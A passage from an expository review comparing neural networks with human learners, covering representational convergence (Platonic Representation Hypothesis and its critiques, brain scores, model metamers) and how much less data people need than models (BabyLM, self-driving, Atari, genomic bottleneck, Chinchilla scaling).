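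People and models mostly failed on different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the models. However, three of the four sets of model results came from GPT-OSS-120B at different levels of effort. Extra arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in about 5% of the programs for human errors and 10–16% of those for the models' errors. People more often left out a drawing or coloring step.

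The method finds a rule that could have produced an answer, but it doesn't show how the solver reached that answer. It probably also misses errors that came from rules more complicated than the correct one, because the changes could replace lines but not add them. At least half of the human errors it reproduced matched more than one program, so even an exact match doesn't establish which rule the person used.

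## Whether networks and brains converge on the same representations

Researchers can also compare how learners encode their inputs, without knowing which procedure each one follows. A network trained on photographs may respond to dogs and wolves with similar patterns of activity, and a language model trained only on text may do the same with descriptions of them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that this agreement grows as models improve. They propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things; photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows.

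Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations suit all of them. Larger networks can express more functions, so if there is a best representation, two large networks are more likely to reach it than two small ones. Neural networks are also biased toward simple solutions, and they expect this bias to grow with size, which should steer large networks away from needlessly complicated representations. The argument about tasks resembles the view that goals shape solutions, since it predicts that learners with many goals in common will develop similar representations.

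Huh and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for an idealized world in which every event produces exactly one image and one caption. Some learners train by telling observations that occurred close together from those that did not. For these learners, the similarity between two observations *a* and *b* ends up equal, apart from a constant, to

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If rain and umbrellas each appear 1% of the time and appear together 0.5% of the time, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance. This ratio is the same in the images as in the captions, so both learners arrive at the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, however, and some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to photograph.

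### Counting shared neighbors

One network may encode a photograph with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, so there is no direct way to match the numbers up. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each network places close together. Suppose the two nearest neighbors of photograph A are B and C in one network, and B and D in another. The networks share one neighbor out of two, so the overlap for A is one half. The score is the average overlap across all *n* items:

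$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{number of neighbors of item } i \text{ that both networks share}}{k}$$

where *k* is the number of neighbors considered for each item.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models by giving 1,024 images from Wikipedia to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision models, and more detailed captions increased the similarity.

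But the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means that the models shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten neighbors. Two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. They also suggest a less Platonic reason for convergence: engineers often aim for human-like systems and build them for similar hardware.

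*Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 components of activity in vision networks and found some that appeared across many architectures and training objectives. These included components that encode what an image means as well as simple visual features.

### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. The first is width, the number of values a layer uses to encode each item. Many measures compare the similarities among all the items at once, and on these measures even unrelated networks score higher as they get wider. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score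 by luck. The highest of ten die rolls, for example, averages 5.8, compared with 3.5 for a single roll.

Their correction estimates how high a score chance alone would produce:

1. Compare every pair of layers and keep the highest score, *s*.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then find the highest score again. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold, τ, that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
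4. Set the corrected score to zero if *s* is below the threshold. Otherwise, calculate

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

Suppose two small models have a similarity score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and two large ones have a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.32. The corrected scores are 0.125 and 0.118, so the large models are no more alike than the small ones.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the overlap between near neighbors, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. More able language models matched the vision models more closely on which items were neighbors, but not on how far apart the items were.

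Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighborhoods. This is a weaker claim than the original Platonic one, because networks with the same overall layout would also have the same neighborhoods. Overall similarity and ability are still correlated at 0.45, but this relationship is much weaker than it appeared in the uncorrected scores.

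### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbor measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on them, so either change could explain the difference in results.

To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, directly or through other items. A tree of five items has four links, so if two networks' trees share three of them, the overlap is 3/4. On the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap also generally rose with ability after the correction.

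You and colleagues then gave each shared link less credit the more the two networks disagreed about its length. After putting both networks' distances on a common scale, they set the credit to

$$w = e^{-|\ln d_1 - \ln d_2|/\tau}$$

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two distances, and τ now sets how much disagreement the measure allows. The last two columns of the table show how much of the original agreement remained.

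| τ | Credit if distances differ by 10% | Near neighbors | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Less than 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Better models gained less of an advantage as the test became stricter, both locally and globally. This is more informative than the drop in scores, which any stricter test would cause. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge much more on which items are related than on the distances between them.

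This is convincing for distances but less so for global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree's links. The tree is therefore partly a local measure, which may help explain why its scores correlated at 0.968 with those for near neighbors. You and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of global structure might behave differently.

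Philosophers have raised separate objections. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity cannot settle what a pattern of activity represents. For example, a pattern that appears for horses, but also for cows on dark nights, could represent horses and sometimes appear in error, or it could represent "horse, or cow in the dark". The paper recommends studying what a system uses its representations for. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of text and images have similar representations but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe the underlying reality as a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge on it.

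### Predicting brain activity from language models

If networks become alike because they learn about the same world, brains might resemble them too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 studies that used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In 22 of them, researchers gave people and models the same material, such as a story, then fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's layers to predict the people's brain activity. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity is the model's brain score.

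In one of these studies, Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size raised the score by about the same amount. But a larger model also puts more numbers into the formula. Lin and colleagues corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, and found that larger models no longer matched the brain better. Gröger and colleagues found a similar problem with width in comparisons between networks.

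Size does not explain all of the resemblance between language models and the brain. Merlin and Toneva found that some of the match between a model and the brain's language areas remained after they accounted for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions, and that further improvement at predicting text did not improve the match.

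The studies provide evidence of some shared structure between models and brains, but much weaker evidence that models keep getting closer to the brain as they grow. López-Cardona and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the studies support the Platonic hypothesis.

### Which object is the odd one out

Psychologists can study people's representations without a brain scanner by asking which of three objects is the odd one out. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million such judgments about pictures of 1,854 objects to compare people with VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. For each set of three pictures, they found the two that produced the most similar activity near the network's output and counted the third as the network's odd one out.

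They then looked for a small set of properties that could predict the choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. The similarities between objects for people and for the network correlated at 0.55. But most of the human properties concerned what an object is or is for, such as being food, while more of the network's were either visual, such as being round or green, or a mixture of the two kinds. Two members of the laboratory sorted the properties without knowing which came from people. Four other networks also tended towards visual properties, though CLIP, which learned from images with descriptions, did so less.

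Even properties that seemed to match could differ. The network's closest counterpart to "animal" was weak for some animals and strong for some cages and wire mesh. People and the network also often made the same choice for different reasons. Given a tomato, a strawberry and a hammer, for example, a person might leave out the hammer because it isn't food, while a network might leave it out because it isn't red.

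Mahner and colleagues caution that people may also rely on visual properties when they recognize an object at a glance. The task asks people to compare objects, which may encourage them to think about meaning.

### Training networks to judge similarity as people do

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used the same human judgments to change networks' representations. They first adjusted one large vision model's representations to match people's choices and how certain people were about them. They then used this "teacher" model to label ten million sets of three photographs, far more than people could have labeled, and trained other vision models to reproduce its labels.

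They tested the models on new human judgments of three kinds. Choosing at random would match people's answers 33% of the time.

| What the judgment required | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Noticing subtle differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Telling one category from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

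The models' scores could exceed the level of agreement among people because the researchers compared the models' answers with the most common human answer, which individuals do not always give.

The biggest gains were in comparisons between broad categories. Before the training, one model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their color, texture or background. Afterward, it represented them as closer to other animals. The models' uncertainty also predicted how long people took to answer better than it had before.

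The new representations were useful for other tasks. When models had to learn each category from one labeled image, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

These results suggest that standard training had not led the models to human-like representations, although the models could learn them. Training on language as well as images wasn't enough either, since Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models had before the extra training, and much worse than the retrained ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human judgments contain mistakes and may vary between cultures, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

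### Images that a network cannot tell apart

A screen can mix red and green light into a yellow that looks the same as pure yellow light, although the two are physically different. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) created metamers for networks and checked whether people could recognize them.

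The researchers started with random noise and chose a layer of the network. Gradient descent usually changes a network's parameters, but they used it to change the image instead, until the layer responded almost exactly as it did to a photograph of, say, a dog. The later layers then responded in nearly the same way too, so the network also classified the image as a dog. People saw the image and chose one of 16 categories.

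People could usually recognize the object when the researchers matched an early layer, but did little better than chance when the researchers matched one of the last layers, where many of the images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments. It also happened with networks that recognize speech, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

Making networks rely less on texture did not make their metamers easier for people to recognize. Training them on images with tiny changes designed to fool them did, though the metamers were never as easy to recognize as natural images. People also could not recognize the late-layer metamers of three networks that ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting activity in the visual system.

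Other networks usually failed to recognize these images too, so quirks of individual networks caused much of the mismatch. People might have similar quirks, but nobody can create metamers for a particular person without detailed access to that person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduced the networks' quirks, so a system does not need them to recognize objects. This makes the comparison with people more meaningful, but it does not prove that people have no such quirks.

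Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) later repeated the main result in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, using networks to test whether metamers were recognizable. Late-layer metamers of single networks were again unrecognizable. Metamers that matched several convolutional networks at once were recognizable, as we would expect if each network has different quirks. The same method failed with a group of standard vision transformers.

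How recognizable these images are also depends on how researchers search for them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found the same drop in recognition for late-layer metamers of standard networks. But another search method found images that differed more from the original photograph but were much better recognized by other networks. A network can therefore treat both recognizable and unrecognizable images as equivalent to the same photograph.

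The metamers are consistent with the evidence that networks agree about which items are neighbors. Researchers measured that agreement on natural images and their captions. Ordinary training does little to make a network separate a dog from a patch of noise it will never encounter, so two networks can agree about every photograph in a test and still disagree about such noise.

### From representations to procedures

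Learners with matching representations can still follow different procedures. The proposed clock and pizza methods of addition both place numbers on a circle, so comparing the circles alone would not distinguish them. Brain scores have another weakness: the formula fitted to predict brain activity from a model's activity may use information that the model does not use to produce its answers.

A mismatch between networks and people can tell us more than a match. If one layer of a network responds identically to a picture of a dog and a patch of noise, and the later layers receive information only from that layer, they can't tell the two apart. People who see a dog in one image and only noise in the other must be processing the images differently from the network.

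Mahner and colleagues tried to identify the properties behind people's choices of the odd one out by removing one property at a time from a statistical model of those choices and recalculating the result. Because they removed the properties only from the model, the experiment does not show that the brain uses them to choose.

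## How much less data people need

Language models are trained on more text than a person could take in over thousands of lifetimes. The size of the gap depends on what we count as data and on what prior knowledge each learner has when we start counting.

### Counting the words

Suppose a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day. By the age of 18, the total is

$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210 \text{ million words}$$

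A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has seen about 50,000 times as much language as a person who has encountered 200 million words, and one trained on 100 trillion has seen about 500,000 times as much. Ten words make roughly 13 tokens, so counting both in tokens would lower these ratios by about a quarter.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He compares 200 million tokens for a person with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model, and calls the difference close to a million-fold. That is near the top of the range. At the low end, 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as many.

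The estimate for people is fairly solid. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, recorded the speech around infants at home and counted roughly 10 million words a year for one child, close to the 11.7 million implied by the calculation above.

The amount of text that models train on is less certain. Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3. These models from 2024 and 2025 trained on between 70,000 and 190,000 times as much text as our 18-year-old has encountered. Higher figures are mostly guesses about models whose developers keep the number secret. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, models would still train on thousands of times as much text as a person encounters.

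### Sight, sound and touch

People also learn from what they see, hear and feel, but there is no agreed way to measure that input in tokens. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still far less than the text used to train a leading model.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 by counting bytes. If each of the two million fibers in the optic nerves carries ten bytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 1,150 terabytes. Ten trillion tokens, at two bytes each, take up 20 terabytes.

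Ten bytes a second is probably too high. Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a whole human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or roughly 10 bits per fiber instead of 80. Suppose the second eye adds a fifth to this, because it sees mostly the same things, and that a child has been awake for 200 million seconds by the age of 12. The child has then received

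$$10^7 \times 1.2 \times (2 \times 10^8) = 2.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

If a token carries about 4 bits of information, 40 trillion tokens carry 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child's eyes have still delivered 15 times as much as the text.

However, bits are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives about 700 million bits and learns almost nothing. Many leading models also train on images, so a comparison that counts what a person sees should count those images too.

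Patel's better objection is that blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. If people became intelligent by taking in billions of tokens of sights or sounds, losing sight or hearing should matter much more. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading probably take in far fewer than 200 million words.

This is a good argument that no single sense is essential, though Patel cites no studies. It is weaker against the idea that experience other than words matters. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and gets responses from other people, and a model trained only on text does none of these things.

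Experiments with networks give mixed evidence on how much sight helps. In 2024, Scientific American reported on a network that learned what some nouns refer to from 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera on one child's head. But images have not helped in the BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest for language models trained on child-sized amounts of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the entries trained on both images and text beat the organizers' baseline models. Children may be better than current networks at using what they see.

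### Learning to drive

Patel points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with the company's supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million and 333 million hours of driving, respectively.

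The teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move and how people behave. That is about 93,000 hours, at 16 waking hours a day, and counting them greatly changes the comparison.

| Driving experience | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years of waking life |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 200 million miles | 330,000 times as much | 70 times as much |
| Tesla, 10 billion miles | 17 million times as much | 3,600 times as much |

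Patel estimates that the companies needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the earlier years. Tesla's total fits this estimate, but Waymo's road miles do not. However, Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

Neither total measures how much data a car needs to learn to drive. The cars covered many of these miles after they had learned to drive, and the companies don't have to train on every mile. Waymo's cars also have to meet a higher standard than a new driver, because they carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and few people would trust a teenager with 20 hours of practice to drive a taxi.

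Still, the teenager's head start does not explain the whole difference. Nobody has yet trained a machine on the equivalent of 16 years of general experience, using videos, games and books, and then taught it to drive in 20 hours.

### Learning in context and learning in weights

A pretrained language model has a head start too. It can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or a new programming tool after reading the instructions once. If we count only the examples it sees after pretraining, the model needs about as few as a person does. But it learns from these examples in context, so it cannot use what it learned once they are no longer in its input.

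Training a model's weights takes far more data than a person needs, even after pretraining. Patel notes that developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading instructions for a single skill, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

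A model might not need many examples to use a new language if it could keep the language's manual in its input. The contrast with people is strongest for skills that a model has to retain. People have no such division between using what is in front of them and retaining it, since they can remember what they learn from a single example for years.

Learning in context also depends on earlier training, and Gul and colleagues report that it is hard to produce in models trained on the amounts of text BabyLM allows.

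### Models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM challenge began in 2023 and has two main limits on training text, 10 million and 100 million words. By common estimates, children encounter their 100 millionth word between the ages of 8 and 13. The organizers' larger collection includes 28 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia. Contestants can replace any of it with text they choose.

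Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared the best entries and related models. BLiMP, the usual test of grammar, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The best model, GPT-BERT, learned by predicting the next token and filling in missing ones. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their combined judgments reach 96%.

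Training on about as many words as a child hears can bring a model near human accuracy on common points of grammar, but it has not done so for the rarer constructions that linguists cite in the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. On a test of these, a GPT-2 network trained on 10 million words scored 65%, where guessing would give 50%. It was barely better than chance at judging how to form questions, and training on 50 million words did not help.

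Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not shown that a learner without a language-specific bias can acquire grammar from only as many words as a child encounters. They add that the models' failures do not prove that such a bias is necessary. Much of the success that Futrell and Mahowald cite comes from models trained on far more words than that, which limits what their case can establish about children.

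Even the 100-million-word limit is generous to the models. Since 2025, the rules have allowed up to ten passes through the text, so a model can process a billion words, while a child hears most sentences once. In earlier years, the organizers argued that people can keep learning from their memories of what they heard. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers gave no evidence for this.

Two GPT-2 networks got the same score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, although one was trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks learn differently from children. Another possibility is that both kinds of text contain enough examples of the grammar in the test.

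Small models have more trouble outside grammar. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten of the highest-scoring models in the 10-million-word contest as of September 2026. They scored only 17–29% on questions about where things are after someone has moved them, and 36–41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5%.

Making the networks bigger helps only up to a point. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained networks with between 13 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Larger networks always fit the training text better, but when trained on 10 million words, the largest did worse than medium-sized ones on some tests. Running the text through the same layer several times, which adds computation without adding many parameters, raised the average score from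 45.1 to 46.2.

### Networks that hear what one child hears

BabyLM's text is a mixture that no single child would encounter. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) instead used transcripts of videos recorded from young children's point of view in 20 English-speaking families. They trained some models on a single family's speech and others on all 2.8 million tokens combined.

On a simple grammar test, small GPT-2 networks trained on one family's speech averaged 55%, and those trained on all the families' speech scored 67%. On tests of world knowledge and of reasoning about categories, the networks scored within a point of the 50% expected from guessing. Scores also differed by several points between networks trained on similar amounts of speech from different families, so the content of the speech mattered as well as the quantity.

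These low scores are weak evidence of what a network could learn from a whole childhood of language, because all 20 families' transcripts together contain about as much language as one child hears in two or three months.

Raviv and colleagues came much closer to recording everything. In a study later published in *Science*, they recorded in homes with cameras and microphones for 12 to 14 hours a day, over as many as 990 days. They collected between 6 and 27 million words for each of eight infants and trained a separate network for each child on the speech that child had heard, in the order the child heard it.

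Each network started with random parameters and received sound instead of text. One part learned to sort the sound into 512 types of very short unit, and the other learned to predict which unit would come next. At the end of each simulated day, the network also replayed speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones.

The networks learned to distinguish 36 to 38 of the 39 English speech sounds. They also learned common words at about the same rate as the children, based on parents' reports of which words the children understood. On average, the networks and the children reached each stage of vocabulary growth 22 days apart.

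The amount of speech strongly affected how many words a network learned. With only 10% of each day's speech, one child's network learned none of the 649 words on a standard checklist by 24 months. With 30% it learned 80, and with 70% it learned about nine-tenths as many as it did with all the speech.

This is probably the closest match so far between a network's language experience and a child's, but it has several weaknesses:

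- The network counted as knowing a word once it could reliably predict the word's sounds. It did not have to know what the word meant, whereas the parents were reporting comprehension.
- Raviv and colleagues adjusted the training settings for each child, partly using the ages at which the child knew 50 words and half of the checklist. Some of the agreement in timing is therefore built in.
- A speech program read the transcripts aloud in clear voices, so the network did not have to cope with background noise or people talking at once.
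- Hearing each day's speech once was not enough. The network needed 25 to 30 exposures a day, which turns 10 million words a year into at least 250 million.

The last point matters most when comparing how much data the network and the child needed. If children's brains replay speech during sleep about as often as the network repeats its training data, the two had similar amounts of experience; otherwise, the network needed many times more.

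### Two hours of Atari

Researchers can also give a person and a machine the same amount of practice. One standard test allows a program 400,000 frames of an Atari game, or a little under two hours of play. In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported results for EfficientZero V2, which learns to predict the results of its moves and plans by simulating the most promising ones. It also revisits its earlier play as its predictions improve.

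The usual score for each game is

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{program} - \text{random play}}{\text{person} - \text{random play}}$$

so 1 means that the program did as well as the human tester. Across 26 games, EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and it beat the human score in 15. The mean is much higher than the median because the program won some games by a huge margin.

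| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program did best at games that reward quick reactions and give points often, and badly at games where players have to explore for a long time before they score. The person beat every deep-learning program in the comparison at nine games, including Frostbite, which Lake, Ullman and colleagues chose in 2016 to illustrate how slowly networks learn.

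The person and the program had equal practice with the real games, but the person already knew about enemies and ladders. Dubey and colleagues found that such knowledge is very valuable in these games. The program started with no knowledge of the world, but it could practice in its own simulations for as long as its computing budget allowed. It still won more than half of the games, which is strong evidence that neural networks do not always need far more real experience than people.

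### Newborn chicks

Experiments with newborn animals can give animal and machine more similar experience, because researchers can control everything the animal has seen. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood raised chicks in chambers that contained a single object, then built copies of the chambers in a video game engine. They trained vision transformers on images captured by a simulated animal as it moved through these copies. The images had no labels, so the networks learned by treating views that came close together in time as similar.

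Both the chicks and the networks learned to recognize objects from new angles, which counts against the common belief that transformers need much more visual experience than brains. But the test is narrow, and the researchers measured recognition differently in the two groups. They observed which object each chick approached, but had to train a simple classifier on labeled images to get answers from the networks.

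### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | What counts as data | What the learners knew beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult and language model | Words heard or read; tokens of training text | Person: inherited biases. Model: nothing from earlier training | Model sees roughly 50,000 to 500,000 times as much |
| Child's eyesight and training text | Estimated bits of information | As above | Child receives about 15 times as much by age 12 |
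| New driver and self-driving cars | Hours on the road | Teenager: 16 years of general experience. Cars: varies | Cars have 330,000 to 17 million times as much, or 70 to 3,600 times if the 16 years count |
| Person and pretrained model learning a new notation | Examples shown | Person: education. Model: trillions of tokens | One example can be enough for both |
| People and BabyLM models | Up to 100 million words for the models, usually with repeated passes | People: a lifetime of language. Models: nothing | Close on common grammar; models much worse on rarer constructions |
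| Infants and Raviv and colleagues' networks | Speech near the child, replayed many times for the network | Infant: inherited biases. Network: random parameters, with settings fitted to the child | Similar vocabulary growth, but the networks learn only the sounds of words |
| Person and EfficientZero V2 | About two hours of play | Person: everyday knowledge. Program: nothing | Program ahead in 15 of 26 games |
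| Chicks and vision transformers | Views of a chamber with one object | Chick: inherited biases. Network: random parameters | Both recognize objects from new angles |

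## What explains the difference in data

The difference in data between people and machines varies so much across comparisons that a single cause is unlikely to explain it. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) suggests that children may need less language because they use their other senses, learn from people who respond to them, and already have concepts when they learn words. Other explanations involve evolution, the size of the brain, and the way it learns.

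### What a genome can hold

Perhaps natural selection did for people what pretraining does for a language model. If so, a fair count of human data would include the experience of our ancestors.

The genome limits how much of that experience could reach a child. Each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs has four possible values, or two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. A network with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is more than a thousand times larger. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel concludes that evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning, while the equivalent of training parameters still happens within a lifetime.

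Some elaborate skills do fit in a genome, since a spider can spin a web soon after hatching. A short rule can describe a large network. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbors" describes a grid of any size. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used two networks to search for such rules in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. The larger network had 636,010 parameters and recognized handwritten digits. The smaller one stood in for the genome. It took the labels of any two units in the larger network and calculated the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produced the whole network.

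The researchers trained the large network briefly on digits, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They used the small network's output as the large network's new starting point and repeated the cycle 500 times. A small network, or "genome", of 1,973 parameters then produced a large network that recognized 94% of digits without further training. A genome of 613 parameters produced one that recognized 79%. A fully trained network recognized about 98%, and a random one 10%.

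But starting with higher accuracy did not always make networks learn faster. On a set of small color photographs, networks built from a genome started at 76% accuracy, then improved no faster than ordinary networks that had reached the same level. On new tasks, a genome for digits slightly slowed down learning to recognize clothes, while a genome for photographs helped a network learn house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of 20, which was as good as copying all the original network's weights. In the simulation in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, networks with an evolutionary history learned faster but started no better, the opposite of the result on color photographs.

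Fitting a network's wiring into a genome was also easier in the simulations than in biology. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that listing every connection in the human cortex would take 100,000 to a million times as much information as the genome holds, while they compressed their own networks by a factor of a few thousand at most. Gradient descent also passed what each network had learned into the next generation's genome, which biological evolution cannot do.

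Evolution can't have given people the equivalent of a pretrained model's parameters, but it could have given them a useful architecture, learning rules and drives. Even features that are short to describe, such as weight sharing in convolutional networks, can matter a great deal.

### How much a larger network would save

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is a very rough guess, the brain is 20 times larger than these models. Larger networks generally learn more from each example, so size might explain part of the difference.

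To see how much, we can use a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and fitted what researchers now call the Chinchilla law, after one of the models:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss on new text, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The fitted exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

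Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to N × D. On a fixed budget, making the network 1% larger therefore means using about 1% less data. This lowers the size term by about 0.34% and raises the data term by about 0.28%. At the best possible split, the two changes cancel out:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size term is then β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. Now suppose the network has unlimited parameters, so the size term disappears. The data term can grow to 1.82 times its previous value before the loss is as high as it was. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

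$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.82^{\,1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

A network only 20 times larger, which is the brain's relative size by Patel's figures, would need about 4.5 times less data. Patel rounds the limit on this reduction to a factor of ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, since they need thousands to millions of times less data than models.

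The exact constants are doubtful. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit and found that the published values did not match the data well, partly because of rounding. But this matters little for the argument, since the limit would be 7.7 if both exponents were 0.34 and 12 if both were 0.28.

More importantly, the limit applies only to models that split their computing budget in the best way between parameters and training text. Developers often train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. Under the published constants, a model with unlimited parameters could match an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 16 trillion tokens with about one-sixtieth of the text. Size therefore explains more of the difference in data for small models than for large ones.

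### Other ways to train on the same text

The essayist Gwern objects that the Chinchilla law describes only one way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with at most 16 billion parameters that saw their text about once, so we cannot use it to predict how little data a differently trained network would need. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) supports part of this objection. It found that the law's predictions got worse for larger training runs, and a network of unlimited size is the most extreme case possible.

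There is also direct evidence that other methods need less data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their networks to 200 million tokens, a little less than the language a person encounters by age 18, but did not limit computation. They first tried the obvious approach, repeating the text and making the network bigger. Both changes helped until the networks began to memorize the text and did worse on new text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

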